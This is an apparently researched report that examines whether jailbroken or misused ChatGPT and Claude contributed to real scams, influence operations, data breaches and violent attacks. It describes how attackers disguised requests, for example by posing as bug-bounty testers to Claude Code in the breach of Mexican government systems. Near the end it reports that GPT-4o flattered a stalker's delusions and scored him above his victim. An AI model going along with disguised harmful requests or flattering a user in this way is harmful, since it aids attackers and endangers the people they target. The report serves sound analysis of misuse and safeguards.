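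People in Poipet also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, write job advertisements promising flights and visas, and discuss escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the material is consistent with reports of people trafficked into scam compounds and forced to work there. If that happened in Poipet, ChatGPT was used to help run a place where people were held against their will, and some of the people typing the scam messages were victims too.

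It is unclear whether any of these scammers bypassed a safeguard. Translating a flirtatious message wouldn't require it. Producing a forged passport, a fake bar card or a list of "kill" values might, because OpenAI's policies forbid using its tools for fraud. The case studies don't record whether ChatGPT first refused or what the scammers told it the documents were for. The scammers may have disguised the purpose of some requests, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the kill values, so ChatGPT seems to have fulfilled at least some of the requests without refusing.

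The money is also poor evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. Scammers could already use free translation software, so ChatGPT's contribution is only what it added beyond that. It is better at keeping up a character over a long conversation, which probably matters in a romance scam. But OpenAI thought that how scammers found victims played a significant role however much AI they used, and that targeted advertising was a key driver in Date Bait.

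In its October 2025 report, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. It also says that people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. If "millions" means at least two million and the ratio is at most three to one, scammers were using it at least about 670,000 times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted, and a "use" might be one translated sentence. If OpenAI failed to detect some scam use, the true ratio would be lower. The ratio also doesn't compare benefit with harm, since a person checking a suspicious text protects mainly themselves, while a scammer can send one generated message to thousands of people.

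### Influence operations

OpenAI compares the reach of influence operations using the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 is activity that stays on a single platform. Category 3 involves several platforms and some pickup by real users. Content reaches Category 4 when mainstream media carry it, and Category 5 when a celebrity or politician amplifies it. The scale measures how far a message spreads, which is easier to observe than whether anyone believed it.

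| Operation | OpenAI's report | Rating | Main known use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations from four countries | May 2024 | 2 or lower | Posts and comments |
| "Tech and Tariffs", China | June 2026 | 1 | Short comments and cartoons |
| Burke Institute, Russia | August 2026 | Low 3 | Posts promoting a website |
| Fake journalists' comments, Iran | October 2026 | 2 | Comments in batches |
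| Fake journalists' articles, Iran | October 2026 | 4 | Polishing articles and pitching them |
| Front organisation in Latin America, Russia | October 2026 | 5 | Internal reports |

The May 2024 ratings come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The ratings have risen since, but in these cases the operations that spread furthest were not the ones for which ChatGPT mass-produced the posts. Six rows are too few to prove a general pattern, though they make it hard to treat a high rating as a measure of ChatGPT's effect.

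The most informative case on what ChatGPT adds has no rating in the table. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. This is rare evidence of what a user does after a refusal. The refusal apparently made little difference, because the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. The user's reports also described forging documents and impersonating American officials to intimidate critics. If those accounts were true, the campaign harmed people, but not because someone had jailbroken ChatGPT.

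OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two smaller Chinese campaigns. In one, the operators posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. In the other, which OpenAI called "Tech and Tariffs", they produced comments and cartoons attacking American trade policy. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying. When asked for a system to monitor online opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it for surveillance. It wrote much of the rest with no apparent refusals, since complaining about an electricity bill is normal political speech.

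OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. The operators told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writer was Russian. Most posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT did not write the articles on the institute's website, which was the more ambitious part of the operation. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

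The October 2026 cases did reach established media. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" respectively. The Russians controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

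In the case that best explains the Category 5 rating, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education office in Peru and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories matching this account appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Bot Mutiny notes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

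It is less clear how much of this reach ChatGPT produced. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, emphasised that the Russians used it to update their bosses, and OpenAI found that in most cases they were not creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that they did sometimes have it forge supposedly leaked documents and write audio scripts, and that some of these fakes appeared online. Some of the operation's false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. The operators could plausibly have bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards by calling a fake leak fiction or training material, but whether they did is unclear from the published accounts.

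The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but nobody has shown how many people read the articles. At least one article was easy to place because Daily Kos, an American political site, published it in a community section that staff don't review beforehand.

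OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, though AI had made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies media manipulation at Clemson University, saw a somewhat larger role for the model. He told NPR that it had helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The two judgements are compatible, because the work that AI makes easier can include writing articles that editors will accept.

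Users in several of these cases got around OpenAI's block on access from Russia and China by using VPNs, which hide a user's location. The people behind "Stop News", a Russian campaign aimed partly at Africa, had their accounts banned in 2024 but were back by 2025. Account bans are a safeguard, so returning after one was arguably a bypass, but a new account doesn't make the model answer anything it would otherwise refuse.

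None of the ratings measures harm in the sense of the five-part test. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, while their effect on public opinion remains in question. OpenAI has some evidence that the quality of the text isn't decisive for how many views a post gets. Posts that an operation generated in a single batch could get tens of thousands of views or almost none, seemingly depending mostly on how popular the posting account was.

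Surveillance could do more direct damage to individuals, but there is even less evidence of harm. One user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by Uyghurs classed as high-risk. OpenAI says the user asked only for a general proposal, not for help building the system, and it could not establish whether anyone ever used such a tool. Anyone harmed by one might never learn that ChatGPT had helped with the proposal.

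### How far to trust OpenAI's account

Outsiders have corrected OpenAI at least once. In 2024 OpenAI rated Stop News as Category 3, largely because the campaign's website seemed to have partnered with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI's rating had therefore overstated the campaign's success, and OpenAI published the correction itself. By August 2025 the campaign's main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

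The Burke Institute findings had stronger independent support. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Fortune's reporting supports the claim that the website was deceptive, but it can't confirm who wrote the promotional posts or how, because only OpenAI could examine the accounts.

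OpenAI has an interest in playing down its models' role, but it also benefits from showing that it catches dangerous people. Its reports present this work as a defence of "democratic AI" against authoritarian governments. The conflict of interest is most obvious in the June 2026 report, where one campaign criticised the data centres on which OpenAI's business depends. OpenAI also linked the other campaign to accounts that claimed, falsely according to OpenAI, that ChatGPT had exposed their data. To its credit, OpenAI did not exaggerate the result, and gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest possible rating.

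Even an investigator with no stake in the findings would have trouble measuring what happens after a user leaves ChatGPT, because successful private deception usually isn't visible the way followers and views are. In an operation called "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to assess the covert activity, which included attempts to manipulate people into giving things away.

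OpenAI's statement that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" is the claim that matters most for jailbreaks and the hardest for outsiders to check. Trellix, Volexity and Proofpoint could examine malware and phishing emails, but not the prompts that came before them, so OpenAI is the only source for the statement. Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that the better jailbreak prompts nearly always worked on GPT-4, so it would be surprising if no serious criminal had ever used one successfully.

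Jailbreaks may be absent from these cases because most of the offenders didn't need them. That fits the scams and influence operations well, since they mostly involved translation, correspondence and ordinary political writing. It fits the malware developer less well, because ChatGPT's refusals gave him a reason to look for a workaround. OpenAI may also be worse at noticing jailbreaks that succeed, since a request the model refuses as malicious is an obvious thing to investigate, while a well-disguised one can look like ordinary work.

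## Has bypassed ChatGPT been used to break into computer systems?

In its reports, OpenAI starts from an account and usually loses track of the user before any attack takes place. Police, who start from the damage and trace it to a suspect's computer, have connected ChatGPT to several break-ins. In one of them, the theft of about 7.25 million customer records from a Japanese internet café chain, the attacker probably bypassed a safeguard. But nobody has shown that any of these attacks would have failed, or done less damage, without ChatGPT.

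Four of the five criminal cases below come from Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department. That probably reflects what Tokyo police choose to announce as much as where such crimes happen.

### The Kaikatsu Club breach

Between 18 and 20 January 2025, attackers sent millions of fraudulent commands to the app server of Kaikatsu Club, an internet café chain, and copied membership records. The operator, Kaikatsu Frontier, had to suspend some of the app's functions. In March it said that about 7.29 million sets of personal information, including names and addresses, might have leaked.

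That December, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old high school student from Osaka. According to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), the police said he had obtained about 7.25 million sets of records with a program he created using ChatGPT. He admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. He had announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media.

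The only evidence of a bypass is a statement from the police, who believe ChatGPT helped the 17-year-old suspect create and modify the program because he avoided direct language about cyberattacks. Kyodo News' *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025) similarly reports that he apparently concealed his true intention.

These descriptions fit two kinds of request. "Concealed his true intention" suggests a disguised request, which is a bypass, such as telling ChatGPT that he was testing a system he was responsible for. "Avoided direct language" could easily mean something closer to a building-block request, such as asking for a program that sends many requests to a server and saves the replies, without giving a reason.

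Neither account mentions a refusal, so it is also uncertain whether a plain request would have failed. It probably would have, since OpenAI's models refused direct requests for attack code from the malware developer the company banned that year. Overall, a bypass in the broad sense seems more likely than not, though there is no sign of an engineered prompt like DAN.

The chatbot was fairly clearly ChatGPT, because Jiji Press attributes this detail to the police. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1295* (2025) lists the system as unknown, but it relies on the company's own notice and Kyodo's story, which doesn't name a product, so the entry doesn't suggest that the police were unsure.

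It is less clear who did what. In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old company employee from Tokyo, who denies parts of the allegations. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026), police suspect him of sending more than 7.24 million commands over the same three days. Kyodo had attributed about 7.24 million commands to the first boy. The number is probably the total for the whole attack, in which case the public doesn't know how much of it each suspect carried out. A 19-year-old collected the stolen records in a database, and police have referred him to prosecutors. Police think others may have taken part, including a boy who was in sixth grade at the time.

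The group had shared the program in a social media chat. If the first boy did bypass a safeguard, nobody else in the chat had to, because they received the finished program. Banning his account afterwards would not have taken the program away from them.

The case is weakest as evidence that the attack depended on ChatGPT. The 17-year-old had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. The 18-year-old, self-taught from about the third grade, had once finished third in one. They needed a program to send 7.24 million commands in three days, or about 28 a second. However, the number of commands is very close to the number of records, which suggests that the program simply requested one member's record at a time. The difficult part was probably noticing that the server would respond to these requests, and none of the accounts credits ChatGPT with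 that. Someone who wins prizes for computer security could most likely have written the rest without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may still have made a difference. It helped modify the program as well as create it, so it might have fixed a problem he couldn't solve. Without it, a teenager who attacks companies for fun might also have given up if the work had dragged on for weeks. There is no public evidence for either possibility, and ChatGPT most likely saved him some hours of work.

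As of July 2026, a year and a half after the attack, police had not confirmed any misuse of the records. The theft and the disruption were harmful, but there was no visible sign of worse consequences, such as fraud against the members.

### Bandai Channel

A later attack provides better evidence of what the attacker could do before he asked ChatGPT. On 4 November 2025, somebody cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Its operator, Bandai Namco Filmworks, had to suspend it temporarily. In July 2026, police arrested a 15-year-old from Saitama on suspicion of obstructing the company's business. They had already arrested him in June for allegedly getting into another person's account.

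According to Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026), the boy found a vulnerability by analysing the company's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to create a malicious program. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the boy described a smaller role for ChatGPT. "I created the source code for the withdrawal process myself," he told police. He said that because the program ran slowly, he consulted ChatGPT and finished it in a different programming language.

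If that is true, he already had a working attack and ChatGPT made it faster. He may be exaggerating, since a young hacker might want credit for the code. But he admitted the crime and gained little by playing down how much ChatGPT helped.

The company noticed the damage and blocked him, but he kept going by changing his IP address, which identifies an internet connection, about 30 times. A faster program cancels more accounts before each block, so ChatGPT plausibly increased the number of people who lost their accounts. The size of the increase depends on how slow the original program was. He could also have let the slow version run for longer, or rewritten it without help.

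None of the reports mentions a bypass. Programmers routinely ask for help making slow code faster, and unless he explained what the program was for, there was little reason for ChatGPT to refuse. The code might have shown that the program cancelled accounts, but a company's own staff also write software that does that. Of the Japanese break-ins, this is the one where ChatGPT most plausibly added to the damage, and stronger resistance to jailbreaks would probably not have prevented it.

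The boy also obtained members' email addresses and nicknames, though police had found no further misuse of them, according to *15歲少年駭入萬代頻道！用ChatGPT攻擊...4.6萬會員遭強制退會* by the Taiwanese journalist 楊 (2026). He said he had no grudge against the company and did it because there were many accounts he could log into.

### Rakuten Mobile

In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16. According to AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), a contact on Telegram had allegedly sold them over 3.3 billion IDs and passwords. They used some of these to log in to the phone company Rakuten Mobile as other people, apparently without needing a software flaw, then signed up for mobile lines and resold them.

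Police believe they obtained at least 2,500 lines in about six months and sold them for around 7.5 million yen ($50,000) in cryptocurrency, or about 3,000 yen ($20) per line. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the arrests covered 105 lines, so the larger total was still a suspicion.

Rakuten confirmed that someone had used stolen passwords to open phone contracts in customers' names. It suspended the contracts, reset passwords and said it had found no leak from inside the company. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications nevertheless treated the incident as a leak of legally protected communications data, because anyone with a customer's password could open a page containing that data.

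Accounts differ on how the boys used ChatGPT. AFP, citing Japanese media, wrote that they had used it to develop their program. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) says that they used ChatGPT as well as a program they had created. An update that the security company Trend Micro added to its *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024) after the arrests says that they used a chatbot to work more efficiently and speed up the processing. None of these accounts mentions the chatbot refusing a request or the boys telling it a false story.

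The boys depended far more on the stolen passwords than on the chatbot. Opening 2,500 lines in six months means about 14 a day, which three people could manage by hand. They probably needed software to find which of billions of passwords still worked, but such programs existed long before ChatGPT. If they wrote most of theirs without ChatGPT, as The Star's version suggests, the chatbot again mainly helped them work faster.

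### The New South Wales court documents

The accounts of the Bandai and Rakuten cases do not include the suspects' prompts. An Australian case may provide some prompts, because prosecutors want to use the defendant's conversations with ChatGPT as evidence.

In early 2025 someone downloaded almost 9,000 sensitive documents from the New South Wales Online Registry, a website for the state's courts. The documents included apprehended violence orders, which protect people from someone they fear, and details of minors. Police seized two laptops and charged a Sydney man that April. According to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used ChatGPT to write Python scripts that let him download the documents in bulk.

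The man, now 40, has pleaded not guilty to four counts of accessing restricted data. His lawyer told the court in September 2026 that the defence might not dispute that he did some of the things alleged. The defence argued that prosecutors must prove he knew his access was unauthorised, not just that he was reckless. The court heard that he was trying to help a friend who was going through bankruptcy proceedings. It then adjourned the case for two weeks, ahead of what could be a longer hearing.

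The chats seem to cover more than code. Prosecutors say he asked for legal advice after the registry blocked his login, and for "coaching" on what to say to police. His lawyer says he asked whether what had been done was unauthorised or a crime. A court might take that question as evidence either that he was honestly unsure or that he suspected he had broken the law.

Whether he bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards depends on how he asked for the scripts. There has been no report that ChatGPT refused him or that he lied to it. Asking for a script that downloads many pages from a website is routine, and researchers and journalists often use such scripts. If he told ChatGPT that the pages were restricted court records and it wrote the script anyway, he got it without a bypass.

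ChatGPT might have made more difference here than it did for the prize-winning teenagers. Downloading 9,000 documents by hand, at one minute each, would take 150 hours, so the script is probably why the breach was so large. The man could have found a similar tool online, or written one if he knew how to program. The court reporting doesn't establish whether he did, but the more than 10,000 pages of proposed exhibits may well show how skilled he was.

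### Ryuki Hayashi's ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment to unlock them. Many people fear that someone with no relevant background could ask a jailbroken chatbot for malware and get it. Of the five, Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old from Kawasaki, near Tokyo, comes closest to this. "I thought I could do anything if I asked AI," he told police, according to The Japan News' *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems*.

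Hayashi made the program around 31 March 2023 and told Kyodo that it took him under six hours. Police found it on devices they had seized while investigating him for fraudulently signing up for a SIM card. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four. He was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI, according to *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024).

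It is uncertain whether Hayashi used an OpenAI model. He combined answers from several AI systems, and prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version of ChatGPT". This could have been another company's model labelled "ChatGPT", or a website that passed his requests to OpenAI's models through the API. Some of the criminal services that Lin and colleagues studied used the API in this way.

The accounts of the bypass also partly conflict. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* says that the man repeatedly rephrased his prompts to get past the safeguards, and police said he had concealed his purpose. But Trend Micro, citing press reports, says he knew about the protections in services such as ChatGPT and deliberately chose services with weaker ones. He used several systems, so he may have done both. If the useful code came from a chatbot without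 safeguards, he didn't have to bypass any to get it.

The case does not meet the test for harm, because police had no reports of damage and Hayashi reportedly never used the program. It is also unclear whether the program would have worked on a real victim's computer. Much of the malicious code that Lin and colleagues got from criminal chatbots that year did not compile.

Hayashi's background makes it more believable that the chatbot made a large difference in his case than in the other Japanese cases. Trend Micro calls the case symbolic because he produced ransomware without ever having had an IT career. He could still have had some technical skill, as the teenagers who taught themselves to program did. But it is hard to find another public case in which the chatbot plausibly supplied most of the technical ability.

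### The breach of the Mexican government

The most detailed evidence about AI in a break-in comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli cybersecurity firm. It disclosed on 24 February 2026 that someone had used AI to break into Mexican government systems, and published a technical report on 10 April. The report covers nine federal and state bodies and a campaign that ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026) gave an earlier count of at least ten bodies, which may be higher because it included a financial institution.

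The attack was much larger than the Japanese ones. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* lists 195 million identities and tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle records with names, addresses and number plates. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. The attacker also took over hundreds of internal systems, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026).

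#### What each model did

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the data collected. Claude Code can write programs and run commands by itself, and Gambit found that it executed about 75% of the remote commands sent to the government's computers. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* gives the same figure. Gambit says GPT-4.1 processed data from 305 servers and produced 2,597 reports.

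Gambit found that the attacker combined AI with manual techniques, so a person, rather than GPT-4.1, may have typed many of the other 25% of the commands. GPT-4.1's reports could have helped the attacker decide which servers to target next, but by Gambit's figures, Claude Code ran most of the commands inside the government's systems.

It is more accurate to say that somebody hacked the Mexican government mostly with Claude, and used an OpenAI model to sort through the results. Much of the coverage names the two models together, so a reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT did the hacking. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican*, for instance, says that a lone hacker used both to extract the records.

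#### Whether OpenAI's safeguards failed

There is good evidence that the attacker bypassed Claude's safeguards. The attacker presented the work as part of a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Particle.news' *Researchers* says the attacker later gave Claude a detailed playbook, and calls the result a jailbreak.

Reports conflict on whether the attacker bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's models. SC Media says that the attacker manipulated "the AI platforms", which implies both ChatGPT and Claude, but Expert Insights says this only of Claude's safeguards. OpenAI said that its tools refused to comply, while Gambit describes extensive use of GPT-4.1. The attacker almost certainly had access to both companies' models, since OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had disabled the accounts involved.

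OpenAI and Gambit could both be right. Someone can ask for attack code, get a refusal, and then have the same company's model summarise a list of files from a server, which looks like a system administrator's request. OpenAI's statement would then be accurate about the requests it recognised as harmful, even though GPT-4.1 kept producing reports. An average of more than eight reports per server also suggests that software was submitting the data automatically, presumably through the API, so a search for suspicious ChatGPT conversations might have missed the activity Gambit counted.

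On that reading, the attacker mostly made building-block requests or got answers without resistance, and did not bypass OpenAI's safeguards. But the attacker may instead have given GPT-4.1 the same cover story they gave Claude, in which case the reports came from disguised requests. OpenAI could probably settle this by publishing what the attacker asked GPT-4.1 and how the model replied.

Gambit sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial reason to describe this one dramatically. Its researchers called the breach a "wake-up call" and said the attacker moved faster than human security teams could match. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, because refusals reflect well on its safeguards. Gambit's specific counts are more persuasive than its general claims about speed, since they imply it had detailed records of the attacker's activity. But the counts still come from one company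 with an interest in publicising the attack.

#### One attacker or several

Most of the coverage describes a single hacker, but Live Science attributes the breach to "a small group of individuals". None of these accounts names a suspect, so neither version can be checked against an arrest.

The number of attackers matters for judging how much AI contributed. If one person broke into nine government bodies in about seven weeks, AI probably did work that would otherwise have required a team. Several experienced hackers might have managed a good part of it without AI, only more slowly.

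#### What GPT-4.1 added

Gambit found that AI greatly reduced the time the attacker needed to get from first access to full control of a system. Most of that saving presumably came from Claude Code, which ran the commands. GPT-4.1's analysis could also have saved a lot of time. If a person needed an hour to go through each server's data, 305 servers would take nearly eight weeks of full-time work, about as long as the whole campaign.

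That is a substantial contribution compared with having no AI, but the attacker had other AI. Claude was already helping with harder tasks and could almost certainly have summarised server data. An open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer could also have done much of the work, and no company could have cut off access to it. So even if AI made the breach possible, the breach might have been just as large if OpenAI had refused every request. GPT-4.1 was also far less capable than the models OpenAI has released since, so its limited role here is a poor guide to how much a newer model could help a similar attacker.

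### Which cases pass the five-part test

| Case | OpenAI model used | Safeguard bypassed | Output used | Harm followed | Less harm without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaikatsu Club | Yes, according to police | Probably | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Bandai Channel | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes | Plausible, through speed |
| Rakuten Mobile | Yes | None reported | Probably | Yes | Not shown |
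| New South Wales courts | Alleged | None reported | Alleged | Yes | Plausible, not shown |
| Hayashi's ransomware | Unclear | Probably, but perhaps not OpenAI's | No | No | Does not arise |
| Mexican government | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Not shown for GPT-4.1 |

None of the six cases passes all five parts of the test. Kaikatsu comes closest, clearly failing only on counterfactual contribution. The Mexican breach also fails on counterfactual contribution as a case about OpenAI, and it is doubtful whether OpenAI's safeguards were bypassed. It is much stronger as a case about Claude, and would arguably pass.

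Bandai, Rakuten and New South Wales already fail on the bypass, because the help that ChatGPT reportedly gave in them was ordinary programming.

In the Japanese cases, the attackers who did damage already had the skills or stolen passwords they needed. The one man who seems to have relied on AI for technical ability did no damage. This fits the view that ChatGPT has mostly saved capable attackers time, but four cases are too few to establish it. The New South Wales defendant could be an exception if the evidence shows that he couldn't program.

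The conclusion about the Kaikatsu case could also change, for example if the boy's prompts showed that ChatGPT had found the weakness in the server or fixed a program he could not get to work. But Japan holds juvenile hearings in private, so the public may never see the prompts.

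## Has ChatGPT helped people plan or carry out violence?

In the best-known cases of individual attackers there is little sign of jailbreaks. The attackers seem to have asked ChatGPT plain questions and got answers. One would expect more jailbreaks here than in hacking, because OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse operational help with violence, and someone who wants to build a bomb usually has to ask about explosives at some point, while a hacker can ask for a script without mentioning the target. The main evidence of jailbreaks comes from former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, who say that trainers taught them to get round refusals.

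### Las Vegas and Florida State

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the fireworks and fuel he had loaded into it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and where to buy materials. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

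Nothing the police described suggests a jailbreak or a cover story. If OpenAI's description is right, ChatGPT identified the subject as dangerous but answered anyway. That might have been the intended response to a general question about explosives or a failure, depending on how much detail it gave. The answers probably made little difference, because Livelsberger had years of military training and his device consisted mostly of camping and firework supplies that anyone can buy.

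The Florida State University case raises a harder question about what ChatGPT should have detected. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others on the Tallahassee campus. The accused student had asked ChatGPT about guns, how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and when the student union was busiest. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said ChatGPT had advised the student on weapons, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people.

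Again, there is no public sign that he had to trick the model. A student planning lunch could ask when the union is busy, and a hunter could ask about ammunition. The questions look alarming mainly when read together. The answers may also have made little practical difference, since a student can see when a building on his own campus fills up, and police said he used a handgun that had belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The answers about guns could have mattered more if he didn't know how to use the ones he had.

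In April 2026, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and demanded records of how the company handles threats of violence. He said that if a person had given the same answers, prosecutors would be charging them with murder. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. It said the answers were factual, drew on information widely available in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal. It also said that after the shooting it had identified an account probably belonging to the accused and passed the information to police.

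Opening an investigation does not prove a crime. Florida law can treat someone who helps or advises an offender as equally guilty, but generally only if they meant the crime to happen. That would be hard to show for a company whose software told a student when a building was busy. OpenAI has said in its defence that each fact was public, but that doesn't explain why the conversation as a whole raised no alarm.

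### Other attackers who used ChatGPT

The list of attackers who used a chatbot is growing. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, cites a tracker with over 30 publicly known cases in which extremists or mass attackers got practical help from AI. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The organisation does not claim that AI caused those deaths, and an attack can be counted even if the chatbot's help made no difference to who died.

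People have asked ChatGPT for very different things. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. A manifesto explains an attack but doesn't help anyone carry it out. The man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Answering either request wouldn't give practical help with arson, and someone with no plan to start a fire might make both.

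The explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 is potentially more serious. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This is the clearest reported case of ChatGPT use before a bombing that killed people other than the attacker. To pass the five-part test, the case would still need evidence that ChatGPT gave the cell usable instructions, that the cell got past a safeguard to obtain them, and that the bomb would otherwise have been weaker or would never have gone off.

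Security agencies rarely release that kind of detail. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers have to some extent moved from human advisers in conflict zones to chatbots such as ChatGPT. He expects more attackers to use AI, but he doesn't expect it to make attacks more successful or much more numerous. If he is right, the number of tracked cases will keep rising even if the number of victims doesn't.

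### A stalking victim's lawsuit

Some people complain that ChatGPT agreed with a dangerous person and that OpenAI missed warnings about him. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, a woman alleges that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, encouraged her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, in his belief that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that powerful forces were watching him. When she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

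After she ended the relationship, he had ChatGPT write dozens of reports about her styled as psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent material like this to her family, friends and managers.

According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had two chances to stop him. In August 2025 it deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and told him it had made a mistake. In November the woman reported him to OpenAI as her stalker and explained how he was using ChatGPT. OpenAI's support team called the report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she never heard from the company again.

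His messages then became more threatening. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. On 8 April, the day before she sued, the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

The woman's account contains no jailbreak, disguised request or refusal that he had to overcome. The closest thing to a bypass appears in one of his emails, where he wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken" and began to agree with him only after thousands of hours of consistent input. This suggests that his persistence overcame some initial resistance. However, he seems to have believed what he was typing, whereas a jailbreaker writes a prompt to defeat a refusal. At the end of December he also had ChatGPT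 convert a sinister message about the woman into Base64, a standard way of encoding data, and sent it to her and her family. Encoding text is usually harmless, and the harm here came from the message and his choice of recipients.

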